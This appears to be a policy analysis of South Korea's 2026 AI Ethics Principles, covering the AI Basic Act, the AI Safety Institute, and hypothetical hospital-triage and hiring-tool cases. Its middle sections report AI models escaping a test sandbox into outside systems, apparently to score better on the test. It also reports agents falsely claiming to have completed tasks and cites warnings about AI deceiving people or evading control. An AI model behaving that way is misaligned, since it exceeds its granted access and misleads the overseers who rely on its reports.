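AI actors should also watch and prepare for ways AI could endanger society or distort public opinion and collective decisions. The Annex lists the document's gravest risks under this statement. People could use AI to spread disinformation on a large scale, carry out sophisticated cyberattacks or increase biological risks. As AI becomes more autonomous, it might also deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself whether or not anyone intended it to. The Annex describes these last three as possibilities that society should keep under review.

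The roles that follow are much more general. Providers should assess the risks and have ways to prevent, restrict or respond to them, depending on how likely and serious they are. From the development stage onwards, they should check for misuse that could cause large-scale harm. Users should limit what they do with AI if they foresee such harm. Government should monitor risks to infrastructure and cyber security, and share information between agencies to spot new dangers early.

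None of these roles mentions deception, evading control or self-copying. Providers are to assess the "operation" of AI as well as its use. That wording is broad enough to cover all three, but a developer who read only the list of roles would not learn that it should test for them. The role for independent research is also narrow. The press, universities, specialist bodies and civic groups are to study how AI affects public opinion, but their role does not include verifying whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders could hardly study that question without the developer's cooperation.

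### Performing as intended

Under the first reliability statement, AI actors must set a minimum level of performance that suits the AI's purpose, and keep the system at or above it under the intended conditions of use. The principles give no figure because how much an error matters depends on the product. Misjudging one song in ten is a minor nuisance in a music app, but a smoke detector that misses one fire in ten is a serious danger. Providers should define the level they need and how to measure it, check that the system reaches it, and identify the conditions in which it might fall short.

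AI should also stay within its intended purpose and the authority people have given it. Suppose someone lets an AI agent read her calendar and book train tickets. If it also opens her medical files, it has exceeded its authority, even if it does so only to find a convenient travel date. Providers should set and manage what a system can access, and be able to detect and respond when it exceeds those limits. The drafters do not expect anyone to predict everything an AI will do. A user who notices an AI exceeding its purpose or authority should stop using the system as it is and report the problem.

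AI actors should try to make systems work under varied conditions and keep checking them during use, because real data and users often differ from those in the tests. When performance falls or something unusual happens, the provider should find the cause and correct it.

### Example: a hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort patients as they arrive in the emergency department. The tool reads nurses' notes and flags anyone who needs a doctor at once. All the figures in this example are invented.

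The software company requires the tool to flag at least 95% of patients who urgently need a doctor. In tests before launch, it flags 970 of 1,000 such patients, or 97%. Six months later, the hospital introduces a shorter form for the nurses' notes, which leaves out details the tool relied on. Over the next month, the tool flags 352 of 400 urgent patients, or 88%, and misses 48, when the minimum would have allowed it to miss 20.

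The fall to 88% is a reliability problem, and it becomes a safety problem when a man having a heart attack stays in the waiting room because the tool did not flag him. Even at 95% the tool would miss 20 patients a month, so the safety principle gives the hospital good reason to have a nurse recheck patients the tool did not flag.

Applied to this case, the roles in the Annex would be roughly as follows:

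| | Before launch | When the detection rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Software company (provider)** | Set the minimum and the way to measure it; test the tool under realistic conditions; identify its limits | Notice the fall, find the cause and correct it |
| **Hospital and its staff (users)** | Learn what the tool can and cannot do; plan to check its results in important decisions | Stop trusting the results as they are; check them and tell the company |
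| **Government and society** | Develop performance standards and tests for medical AI | Look for similar faults in public hospitals; study such cases and share the findings |

Because the hospital runs the tool, it may also be a provider and share the company's role of monitoring performance.

Noticing the fall may be the hardest part, because the tool's output doesn't show which patients it missed. Someone has to compare the patients it flagged with what the doctors later found. The hospital has those records, while the company knows how the tool performed in testing. The principles call for continuous checks and for the organisations involved to share information, but they don't specify how often to check. If the tool missed 28 more patients a month than permitted, a hospital that checked once a year might not find the fault until more than 300 extra patients had been missed.

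The company also chooses its own minimum. If it had chosen 85%, the tool would still meet the standard at 88%. It could also raise the detection rate by flagging almost everyone, but that would make the tool useless to the nurses, so a sensible standard would limit false alarms too. The Annex says government should develop technical standards for each field, but the principles' only "must" depends on the company's own figure until there is a standard for triage.

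The principles also do not specify whether the hospital should switch the tool off while the company looks for the cause. The staff could keep using it and check its results more carefully without violating the principles.

### The incidents of 2026

According to PyTorchKR, the government's slides cited the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, as well as Anthropic's decision in April to release its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Anthropic limited the release because the model could find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them.

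Both companies have confirmed the break-ins. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the real systems of three outside organisations through an internet connection that should not have been available in the tests.

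The statement on permitted authority applies to such tests because the government defines an AI system's life cycle to include developing and verifying models. Under that statement, a provider should control what a model can access and detect when the model exceeds those limits. Both companies later promised improvements of this kind, with stronger protections around tests and closer monitoring.

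The incidents are weaker evidence for the Annex's warning about AI that evades control. OpenAI's models broke out of their environment, apparently to score better on the test they were taking. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by Claude to escape and no case of it copying itself elsewhere. It attributed the incidents mostly to mistakes in the set-up. This was Anthropic's own assessment, and the company was still arranging an outside review.

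### Missing thresholds, tests and deadlines

The safety and reliability principles offer little to check a developer against for risks this serious. They set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, require no specific test, give no deadline for reporting incidents, and name no body to evaluate models. The AI Basic Act has binding safety duties for very large models, but the principles do not refer to them.

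The lack of thresholds is the easiest of these gaps to defend. The principles cover everything from recipe apps to factory machinery, so no single threshold would suit them all, and the promised self-checklists for each sector could include suitable ones. This defence is weaker for biological risk and self-copying, because those dangers come mainly from a small number of very capable models, whatever sector uses them. The drafters could have recommended a common set of tests for those models without burdening anyone else.

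The lack of a reporting deadline is harder to justify. Under the principles, users should tell the company or another appropriate body when they find a dangerous fault or serious misuse, but providers have no matching role of telling the government or the public. Anthropic's tests affected three organisations, and the two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything until it contacted them. A developer in South Korea could carry out every provider role under safety and reliability without reporting such an incident to anyone outside the company.

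Some other governments have gone further. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, covers laws in California, New York and Illinois that deal with incident reporting. Australia is also preparing legislation to require risk assessments and incident reports, according to 김. It would be unfair to expect a voluntary text to work like these laws, but voluntary commitments can be specific too. 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary commitment at the White House that extends safety checks to outside audits and supervision by their boards.

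### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute could do much of the missing work. It opened in November 2024 as part of a state research institute under the Science Ministry, and the AI Basic Act has an article on it. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of AI risks that need national attention: models that could help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could get round human oversight. Both are close to risks in the Annex. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) describes a visit in the autumn, when the institute was testing new Korean and foreign models for dangers to cyber and national security, and for what AI agents might do on their own.

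The institute has tested many models but published little about them. ZDNet Korea reported in June 2026 that the institute had examined 42 models in about 16 months and had released only a list of their names and what it had tested. The main exception was Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored higher on several safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The comparison was undemanding because both of those models were more than a year old by then.

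A more informative joint study with Singapore's safety institute, published in June, looked at whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Agents that were good at their tasks did not always handle data safely, which supports the principles' separate treatment of safety and reliability. Some agents also claimed to have finished a job without using the tools it required. The report gave detailed figures but withheld the models' names, so a company could not use it to choose a safer product. Kim Myung-joo, the director of South Korea's safety institute, promised to publish nearly everything from future tests unless the developer objected.

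The timing of checks is a bigger problem. Two weeks before the date on the approved principles, Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that South Korea had no system for checking models before their release, and that the 42 models were already on the market. In November, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026) that the institute had taken part in assessments at Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. These assessments may have concerned particular uses of AI and not the release of new models, so they do not necessarily contradict the August report.

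The institute cannot approve or stop a release. It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. It also has no guaranteed access to new models. Kim said that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and that it would have to secure access through diplomacy and rule changes. The institute signed an agreement with OpenAI in June, and the Science Ministry has signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to ZDNet Korea, these cover shared test methods, safety in Korean and tests of AI agents. They may improve access, but cooperation on methods does not give the institute the right to examine every important model before release.

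Even if foreign institutes did more testing, local testing would still be worthwhile because the same model can give safer answers in English than in Korean, or the reverse. The institute has asked the government for a facility, cut off from outside networks, where South Korean companies could test their models. The request responds directly to the kind of incident in the government's slides, but OpenAI had also described its test environment as highly isolated, so someone would need to check the facility's security.

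Kim's advice on AI agents is also more precise than the principles, which call for a person to be able to intervene "where necessary". Kim would separate mistakes that are easy to correct from actions that are hard to undo. A person would have to approve before an agent deletes important files or spends money. Kim also wants developers to log an agent's instructions and actions, so that investigators can tell whether the user or the AI was at fault. Both ideas would fit easily into a self-checklist as yes-or-no questions for companies.

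For harm that occurs after release, the institute plans to open a website, in early 2027 at the earliest, where people can report dangerous AI and find out which agency can help. In November, the institute and the ministry recruited 80 members of the public to look for faults. The institute will verify what they find and pass it on to the companies concerned. These measures could partly make up for the missing reporting system, but they depend on the public noticing a problem, which is unlikely when the only evidence is in a company's own test records.

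## Do the principles have legal force, and could they gain it?

The AI Ethics Principles have no legal force of their own, but they could gain some indirectly. A ministry might copy them into its rules, or a public body might make them a condition of a contract. Parliament might turn them into law, and a judge might use them to decide what a careful company would have done.

### What Article 27 does

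According to the South Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the AI Basic Act authorizes ethics principles on safety, reliability and accessibility. The approved text has one principle on safety and another on reliability, and it covers accessibility under fairness and inclusiveness. It also covers privacy, accountability and other matters that are not in the firm's short description. Including them would be more controversial if the principles were binding.

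*Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the parts of the Act that the science minister can enforce with orders or fines, and Article 27 is not among them.

The South Korean government calls the text non-binding and says in the Annex that it cannot be read as creating new duties. This protects companies from an official who treats the 127 roles as legal requirements, but it gives less protection against later rules. If a financial regulator copied one of the roles into a binding rule for banks, the duty would come from the regulator's own powers, and the sentence in the Annex would not prevent it.

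Article 28, the next in the Act, covers ethics committees that private organisations set up to regulate themselves. CSET notes that the law encourages them. Article 30 covers government support for verifying and certifying that AI is safe and trustworthy, and DLA Piper describes the ethics principles as a way to support self-verification and certification. A company could therefore adopt the principles, ask its own committee to check its products against them, and perhaps seek outside certification. It could also add the principles to its staff rules and discipline employees who broke them, but that would be the company's choice.

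### What the AI Basic Act requires

The binding duties begin with Article 31. They apply to "AI business operators", which either develop and provide AI or offer products and services that use another operator's AI. The table below is based on DLA Piper's account.

| Duty | Whose AI it covers | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell users in advance that a product uses AI** (Article 31) | High-impact and generative AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
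| **Label AI-generated content, including deepfakes** (Article 31) | Generative AI | Order to stop or correct the violation |
| **Assess and reduce risks, and report on the measures taken** (Article 32) | The most powerful models | Order to stop or correct the violation |
| **Take safety and reliability measures, including human oversight** (Article 34) | High-impact AI | Order to stop or correct the violation |
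| **Make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights** (Article 35) | High-impact AI | No order or fine listed |
| **Appoint a representative in South Korea** (Article 36) | Operators with no address or place of business in the country | Fine of up to 30 million won |

A model counts as one of the most powerful if it took more than a set amount of computation to train, relies on cutting-edge technology, and could significantly affect people's safety or basic rights.

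The maximum fine, 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), is small for a large company. In three of the six rows, a company faces this fine only if it disobeys an order from the minister. The minister can issue the order after the ministry learns of a possible violation or receives a complaint, and investigates. If the order forces a company to suspend its main product, the company may lose far more than the maximum fine in a week.

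The Act bans no uses of AI outright, unlike the European Union's law, and DLA Piper finds no clear rule in it on unfair bias. It requires human oversight only for high-impact AI. The principles' statements on bias and human intervention therefore go beyond what the Act requires for an ordinary customer service chatbot.

Companies must decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and can ask the minister if they are unsure. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that six months after the Act came into force, industry was still raising concerns about how to tell what counts as high-impact.

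### The position in December 2026

*Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026) reports that the Act came with a one-year grace period, which lasts until late January 2027 if counted from the day the Act took effect. The Act's duties already exist, but their enforcement has hardly begun.

Parliament amended the Act before it took effect, and the government filled in the details by decree on 20 July 2026. Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when they buy, and there has been new support for people who have difficulty using AI. The amendment also defined training data and created a legal basis for AI research institutes. Most of this helps the industry. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (13 October 2026) describes a further amendment that also helps the industry by requiring training data built with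 government money to go to a shared platform called AI Hub.

Members of parliament have proposed many other changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August alone. By 7 August, seven had gone to the responsible committee and two were still at the stage of public notice. They include proposals to:

- let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety
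- make companies define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do
- require security reviews before public bodies use AI
- exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty
- divide the labelling duty between the developer of a model and the company that builds a service on it

The first three would add to the rules, the fourth would relax them, and the fifth would mainly clarify them. So companies probably won't find every change to the Act a new burden.

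The Science Ministry is also preparing amendments. In late March it set up a group of about 50 people, with separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reports that a smaller group began turning their ideas into draft articles in September, and that the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter. Where opinions differ sharply, the drafters may offer two or more versions of an article.

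This group is separate from the one that wrote the AI Ethics Principles, and a different public agency supports it. It is also considering AI agents and physical AI, two of the developments that led the government to revise its ethics text. The principles could easily influence the draft articles, but the reports do not mention any plan to copy the principles into them.

### Example: a tool that screens job applicants

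Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 100 jobs. It uses a tool from a software company that scores every application and rejects the lowest 1,500, so that managers read only the other 500. The tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. One of the applicants it rejects is a woman who spent four years at home with her children. (The case is invented.)

The Act's definition of high-impact AI includes judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, and gives employment as an example. A tool that rejects three quarters of applicants before anyone reads their applications very probably qualifies. The software company therefore has to tell users in advance that the tool uses high-impact AI, take safety measures that include human oversight, and make an effort to assess the tool's effects on basic rights.

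The supermarket, by contrast, is using the tool for its own hiring and does not offer an AI product or service to anyone. These duties probably do not apply to it, based on DLA Piper's description of who counts as an operator. The software company has to notify its users, but the user here is the supermarket, so the applicant may never learn that software rejected her.

Article 3 of the Act gives people affected by AI a right to ask for a clear explanation of a result, as far as technically and reasonably feasible. But an applicant who thinks a manager read her application has little reason to ask. Privacy law may also help. 양 (2025) notes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act gives people rights of consent and information in relation to AI.

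The principles recommend more for her than the Act requires:

| | AI Basic Act | AI Ethics Principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | The software company must tell the supermarket | Providers should make sure that applicants know too |
| **Human oversight** | The software company must include it in its safety measures | The supermarket should check the results and intervene where necessary |
| **Bias** | No clear rule | The software company should look for bias and reduce it; the supermarket should take care not to disadvantage any group unfairly |
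| **Explanation** | The applicant may ask for one, within limits | The software company should provide the criteria and main grounds, and a way to request them |
| **Harm** | No specific remedy among the duties above | The software company should give her a quick way to ask for a remedy |

If the software company does not notify the supermarket, it risks a fine once the grace period ends. If it provides no human oversight, the minister can order it to correct the fault or suspend the tool. If it never tests for bias, it has ignored a principle, but the Act sets no penalty for that. The same is true if the supermarket lets the tool reject people without checking any of the results.

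Other laws still prohibit both companies from discriminating in hiring. But the applicant would have difficulty detecting discrimination, because she sees only her own rejection and not the full set of 2,000 scores, where a pattern would be visible. If both companies followed the principles, someone would have looked for that pattern before she applied, and she would know that she could ask for the reasons. In this case the voluntary recommendations would help her more than the binding duties, but only if the companies chose to follow them.

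The law may soon extend further into the workplace. One of the nine bills, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other members, would expand the high-impact category to include AI that has a major effect on job placement, work allocation and personnel management. If the supermarket later hired the woman and used software to decide her shifts, the bill would make it much clearer that the software was high-impact.

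### The fear of regulation

Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), an editorial published the day the government announced the principles, reports industry's concern that they "could eventually expand into detailed preemptive regulations". Preemptive rules apply before any harm occurs, so a company might have to prove a product is safe before selling it.

There are good grounds for this concern. The government is making the principles the basis for sector standards, and in the preamble it also promises the policies and 제도 needed to build them into the development and use of AI. 제도 means institutional arrangements in general, which can include legal ones.

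Money Today reports that at the August debate, Kim Kyung-man of the Science Ministry called for agreed standards "before enacting laws", which could suggest that laws will follow. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of parliament, said there that the principles would be monitored in practice and supported through legislation and institutional frameworks.

A company might therefore expect the government to start with a voluntary checklist, turn it into an industry-specific guideline, and finally ask parliament to make the guideline compulsory. By then, companies that had reported following the checklist would find it hard to argue that the rules were unworkable, and other companies' refusal to use it would seem to show that a law was needed. Small firms might be the worst off, since they would have to prepare for rules whose final form they could not predict.

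The fear also reflects existing complaints about the AI Basic Act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (September 2025), from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, warned that the Act's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine its strengths. Companies that already consider the law too crude have little reason to welcome more requests from the government.

Still, the remarks were vague. Kim may have meant that the country should agree on its values before it argues about legislation, which would be a reason to legislate slowly. Money Today's report of Lee's speech mentions no bill and no principle she wanted to make binding. Legal support for the principles might mean money for training or free advice for small firms, which companies have asked for.

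### The government's reply

Choi Woo-seok, who presented the draft for the Science Ministry, responded that the ministry had not written the principles to impose regulation. If people followed them properly, he said, there would be "no need for additional regulatory measures".

This is partly reasonable, because legislators usually act when they see a problem, and good conduct could prevent some problems. But the promise is conditional, so companies could also read it as a warning of what will happen if they ignore the principles. The ministry has not said how it will measure compliance or how much would be enough. A careful company also cannot control its competitors. If 50 firms test their hiring tools for bias and another firm causes a scandal, the new law will probably apply to all 51.

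A firmer reassurance came on 6 November, when the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, adopted a framework for AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should focus on clarifying the current rules for companies instead of adding duties. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's standing vice-chair, said the aim was legislation that companies could predict and that would reassure the public, according to the Electronic Times.

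The framework has exceptions. It favours a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover. It also calls for fast legislation when the misuse of AI creates a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. That is narrower than regulating every imaginable risk in advance, and it should ease the fear that Financial News described, though it would not reassure a company whose product had already hurt someone.

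The framework guides ministries when they draft or revise laws, but members of parliament can still introduce their own bills. In the roughly 29 months from the start of the current parliament to 19 October 2026, members and the government introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. Most bills never become law, so the total is a better measure of political interest than of future regulation. Still, the committee cannot promise companies that AI law will stay stable for the next few years.

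### Sector guidelines

The principles are most likely to gain force through the guidelines of particular ministries and industries, because the government already plans to use them that way. South Korea did something similar after the 2020 Standards. In 2023, the Science Ministry and KISDI published self-checklists, one for general use and others for chatbots, writing tools and image recognition. In 2023 and 2024, the ministry and a telecommunications standards association published eight guidebooks on developing trustworthy AI, including one for hiring.

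DLA Piper lists all of these as guidance or voluntary codes, and describes the guidebooks as reference material. They are more detailed than the 2020 Standards but still not compulsory. The software company in the example could have consulted the hiring guidebook, but it did not have to. This precedent supports the government's reply, since years of guidance did not by themselves produce binding rules on the same points.

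The Interior Ministry's ethics principles for the public sector are closer to an obligation. Financial News reported in November 2025 that they covered public interest, transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and privacy. They are for employees of central and local government, public institutions and local public corporations, and come with more than 90 checklist items. Staff assess their own work, and a feedback system is meant to use the results to make adjustments. The ministry planned to consult academics and public employees before finalising the principles.

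The reports mention no penalty for a poor result, but a civil servant whose manager asks for a completed checklist cannot take it as lightly as a private company can take a national declaration. A principle can therefore have more force inside an organisation that adopts it, even if its legal status stays the same.

The Interior Ministry's list also shows how much work is needed to align existing guidelines with the national principles. Five of its six principles have close counterparts in the national text, and the sixth, public interest, resembles the common good. But the list has no heading for human-centredness or reliability. If the ministry follows the preamble and builds on the new principles, it may have to add items on over-reliance, minimum performance or keeping AI within its permitted authority. A city office that now checks whether a chatbot protects residents' data might then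 also have to check how often it gives them wrong answers.

Some lawyers want a more formal arrangement. In the newspaper column *AX자율규제, 장식품이 아니라 주력 규제가 돼야*, 이 (2026) calls for "co-regulation", in which the government would set standards and supervise how companies carried them out, self-regulatory bodies would check compliance, and companies would take responsibility for ethics as well as innovation. Companies might still write their own detailed rules, but they would have to show that they followed them. By contrast, nobody supervises private companies' compliance with the AI Ethics Principles.

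### Public procurement

The state can also influence companies as a customer. A public hospital or city government that buys AI can ask for things the law does not require, and a company that refuses will lose the sale.

The AI Basic Act has a precedent for this. Companies only have to make an effort to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights, and DLA Piper lists no fine for not doing so. But under Article 35, public bodies are to give priority to AI that has been assessed this way. For a company that sells mainly to the state, the assessment may therefore matter more than some duties that carry a fine of 30 million won, since a single contract could be worth many times that amount.

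A public buyer could treat the AI Ethics Principles in the same way, for example by asking every bidder for a completed self-checklist. The published accounts of the 2020 Standards and the new principles do not mention a tender that required bidders to follow either of them. But the idea would fit current policy. Since July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first, which gives them more influence over AI companies. *공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야* (남, 2026) reports on a discussion in parliament on 10 August about changing how the state orders and contracts for AI. Lee Ju-hee, who was involved in the discussion, promised legislative support for the principles four days later.

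Making the principles a condition of public contracts would probably be the easiest way to give them practical force, because it needs no new penalty and affects only companies that want those contracts. The result would depend on what buyers asked for. A yes-or-no checklist would mostly reward firms that are good at paperwork. A city buying a tool to screen welfare claims would learn more by asking for the error rate in each age group, and it could write a maximum error rate into the contract.

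### New statutes

Parliament could turn some of the principles into law, and this has arguably happened once already. The 2020 Standards included transparency and safety as voluntary requirements. Four years later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which made certain kinds of transparency and safety compulsory.

It is hard to know how much the 2020 Standards contributed to the Act. The Act came after the spread of generative AI and a wave of legislation abroad, so parliament might well have passed something similar without the Standards. The Act also reflects only part of them. The Standards called for respect for diversity and for keeping bias in data low, but the Act still has no clear rule on bias.

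A February 2023 proposal would have written basic principles for AI into a statute (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability*, 2023). It evidently did not become law, since DLA Piper calls the AI Basic Act the first statute with legal requirements specific to AI.

The pending bills are a useful test of the fear that the new principles will lead to regulation. The bill on AI agents closely resembles the reliability principle, because both would keep an agent within limits that people have set. But Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven other members introduced the bill on 25 June, seven weeks before the ministry presented the draft that added a reliability principle, so the bill cannot have copied a principle that was not yet public. Its sponsors and the drafters of the principles were probably responding to the same technology.

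The principles could still affect what happens to such a bill. Its supporters can now say that the government and industry have accepted the idea in voluntary form. Kakao's representative made a version of this objection about training data, where the law is still unsettled. The argument has some force, but opponents of a bill can reply that a voluntary standard already exists and that parliament should first see whether it works.

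The government can also extend the Act without a new law, because the definition of high-impact AI lists ten areas and allows a presidential decree to add others. If a decree added companion chatbots for children, for example, their makers would have to meet the Act's duties on notice, safety measures and human oversight. The principles already include advice that makers of such products consider mental health, and the decree would make part of that advice binding.

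### Courts and reasonable care

A court might use the principles even if no official enforces them. Suppose the rejected applicant finds out about the tool and sues the software company for negligence. The judge may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, meaning whether it did what a competent and careful company would have done. Her lawyer could point out that the national principles recommend checking such tools for bias and that the company never did.

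The principles would be evidence of what the government and at least part of the industry considered good practice in 2026, even if the judge did not treat them as law. The software company could reply that the principles are expressly voluntary and that the Annex should not be read as adding duties. That reply would be stronger against a claim based on the principles alone than against one based on an existing duty of care, where the court would use the principles only to help decide what that duty requires.

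Lawyers saw some practical weight in the 2020 Standards too. Shin & Kim told clients at the time that compliance was voluntary, but that businesses should pay attention because the Standards set out the direction for AI development across the country. The firm did not predict that courts would apply them, and DLA Piper's guide cites no South Korean ruling that does. A guide to regulation would not necessarily include such a ruling, so its absence is weak evidence of how judges would respond.

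Under the statement on bias, AI actors should "endeavour" to prevent it, so a biased result in such a case would not in itself show that the company had departed from the principle. The applicant would do better to ask for the company's test records. If the company had compared the scores of people with and without career breaks, found the difference and tried to reduce it, it could use the same principle in its defence.

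## Why does industry object to disclosing training data?

At the debate on 14 August, Kim Kyung-hoon of Kakao urged caution about including training data disclosure under the transparency principle. According to a report by 김, the reasons were that the extent of disclosure affects copyright, trade secrets and the industry's competitiveness, and that lawmakers had not finished discussing it. Money Today quotes Kim's concern that including it "could influence future legislative discussions".

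Kim welcomed the text as a whole. To keep improving it, Kim suggested that companies apply the principles through self-checklists and impact assessments and share the problems they run into, and that the government revise the principles in response.

The reported objection comes mostly from Kakao. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI Software Industry Association spoke about small firms' needs at the same debate, but neither newspaper reports the association commenting on training data. Other South Korean developers may well share Kakao's view, since companies elsewhere have resisted similar demands. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 over a state law on training data, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. Google has declined to answer individual questions about its training data under a voluntary code in Japan.

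An example helps to show what is at stake. Suppose a company in Seoul trains a language model on licensed news and web pages. It buys the right to use 8 million articles from three newspapers. It also runs a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, and collects 300 million pages from 500,000 websites. One of the sites belongs to a novelist who has posted 40 short stories there. The newspapers know that the company has their articles, because they sold them. The novelist knows nothing about it. (The company, the novelist and the figures are imaginary.)

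### Copyright, trade secrets and competition

Kim gave the three reasons only briefly, but it is fairly easy to see how each would apply to the company in Seoul.

Companies object partly because copyright owners might use a list of sources to sue them. A company that named 500,000 websites it had copied would give each owner the first piece of evidence for a claim. A competitor that copied the same pages but published nothing would be safer. Creators would reply that disclosure is meant to give them this evidence, and that a company has no legitimate reason to hide unlawful copying. That reply is convincing where the law is clear, but less so where nobody can tell a company whether its copying was lawful, which is roughly the position in South Korea now.

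Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold only some facts about training data. South Korean law protects information as a trade secret if it is not publicly known, has economic value of its own, and is kept secret by its owner. The names of the three newspapers would be unlikely to qualify if the company had announced the deals. The prices it paid might qualify, and so might the share of news in the final mix or the filters it used to remove badly written pages. The list of 500,000 websites is a less clear case, because anyone can visit the sites, but choosing them from many millions may have taken the company months.

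Disclosure could make a company less competitive, because a rival could copy its choice of sources or offer the newspapers more money when their contracts ran out. A fourth newspaper could see how heavily the model relied on news and raise its price. Compliance may also be uneven. A South Korean company that works closely with the Science Ministry may feel it has to follow a voluntary text, while a foreign developer can ignore it. This is true of all seven principles, so it is a reason to single out disclosure only if disclosure is a greater burden than the rest. It is probably a greater burden than, for example, telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

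All three reasons depend on how much detail the company has to give. A rival or a lawyer would learn a great deal from a file with all 300 million web addresses, but almost nothing from the statement "We used licensed Korean news and public web pages." Kim's objection is therefore hard to judge without knowing which kind of disclosure the government had in mind.

### What the approved text asks for

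The approved text does not make clear why industry objects to disclosing training data. Disclosure appears only in the Annex, as the last of four provider roles under the first transparency statement. There the South Korean government asks providers that use copyrighted or otherwise protected material, in training or in a product or service, to give "necessary information" such as the source of the material and how they used it.

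This is broader than training data disclosure in one way. It also covers a chatbot that looks up news articles while it answers a question, even if nobody trained the model on them. In other ways the role is very open:

- **Who receives the information.** The role does not specify anyone. The statement above it refers to stakeholders, and the explanation mentions users and affected persons. The novelist should count as an affected person, since training the model may affect her rights. But the company could put a sentence in its terms of service, which she will never read, and say that it had provided the information.
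- **What counts as a source.** It could be "the web", the name of a website or the address of a single page.
- **When to provide it.** The Annex sets no date, and providers have no role of answering a creator who asks.

The protection for trade secrets is placed slightly awkwardly. The role of considering trade secrets falls under the second transparency statement, on explaining how an AI reaches its judgements, while the role on protected works falls under the first, which allows only the amount of detail to vary. A company would probably rely on the trade secret caveat anyway, since its wording is general and the drafters probably didn't mean to protect secrets in only one half of the principle.

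A company that wanted to avoid disclosure altogether could more convincingly argue that the role in the Annex goes further than the principle it explains. The Annex is not supposed to widen the principles or add duties, and the first statement is mainly about telling people that someone has used AI. The statement also covers other "necessary information", but whether that includes the origin of the training data is debatable. If it doesn't, the company could disregard the role under the government's own rule.

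The text also offers little to a creator who does find out. The preamble raises the issue of fair compensation, but none of the 20 statements or the roles mentions paying creators or asking their permission. The closest is a role under accountability, in which providers take steps to prevent infringements of rights while they develop, supply and run AI. Under the same part of the Annex, providers should also warn users against infringing intellectual property with AI, which makes the text more specific about infringement by users than by developers.

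### Did Kakao's objection change anything?

The published record does not show whether the drafters put training data disclosure in the Annex from the start or moved it there from one of the main statements after the debate. If they moved it, that was a real concession to Kakao.

In 김's report, Kim objected to 공개 (making something public). Under the approved text, providers are to 제공 (provide) information, which they could do privately. The drafters may have softened the wording after the debate, but it is just as possible that the draft already had the milder verb and that Kim or the reporter paraphrased it. Companies may also have raised the point months earlier, when the ministry consulted industry before the May draft.

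Kakao has little to fear from the wording of the principles, since it could follow the rule in the Annex by publishing two lines on its website.

### The case for disclosure

Creators argue that they cannot ask for payment or refuse permission if they do not know that a company has used their work. 천 (2026), in *AI 학습 자료와 저작권 논란*, a column in the newspaper Busan Ilbo, calls this the biggest problem for South Korean rights holders. They can hardly find out how an AI company obtained their books, or whether it trained a model on them.

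The column's main example is a US class action against Anthropic, which allegedly downloaded more than 7 million pirated digital books. The company agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle claims over about 480,000 works, and a US court gave final approval in July 2026. The list of eligible works included 21 books by South Korean authors, among them Shin Kyung-sook and Han Kang, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The Literature Translation Institute of Korea told the authors and promised to help them file claims.

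The settlement comes to about $3,100 per work, or some $65,000 for all 21, before legal fees and any share for publishers. The authors could claim even this modest sum only because a lawsuit in another country had produced a list. That list covers books the company had pirated copies of, which does not prove that it trained a model on them.

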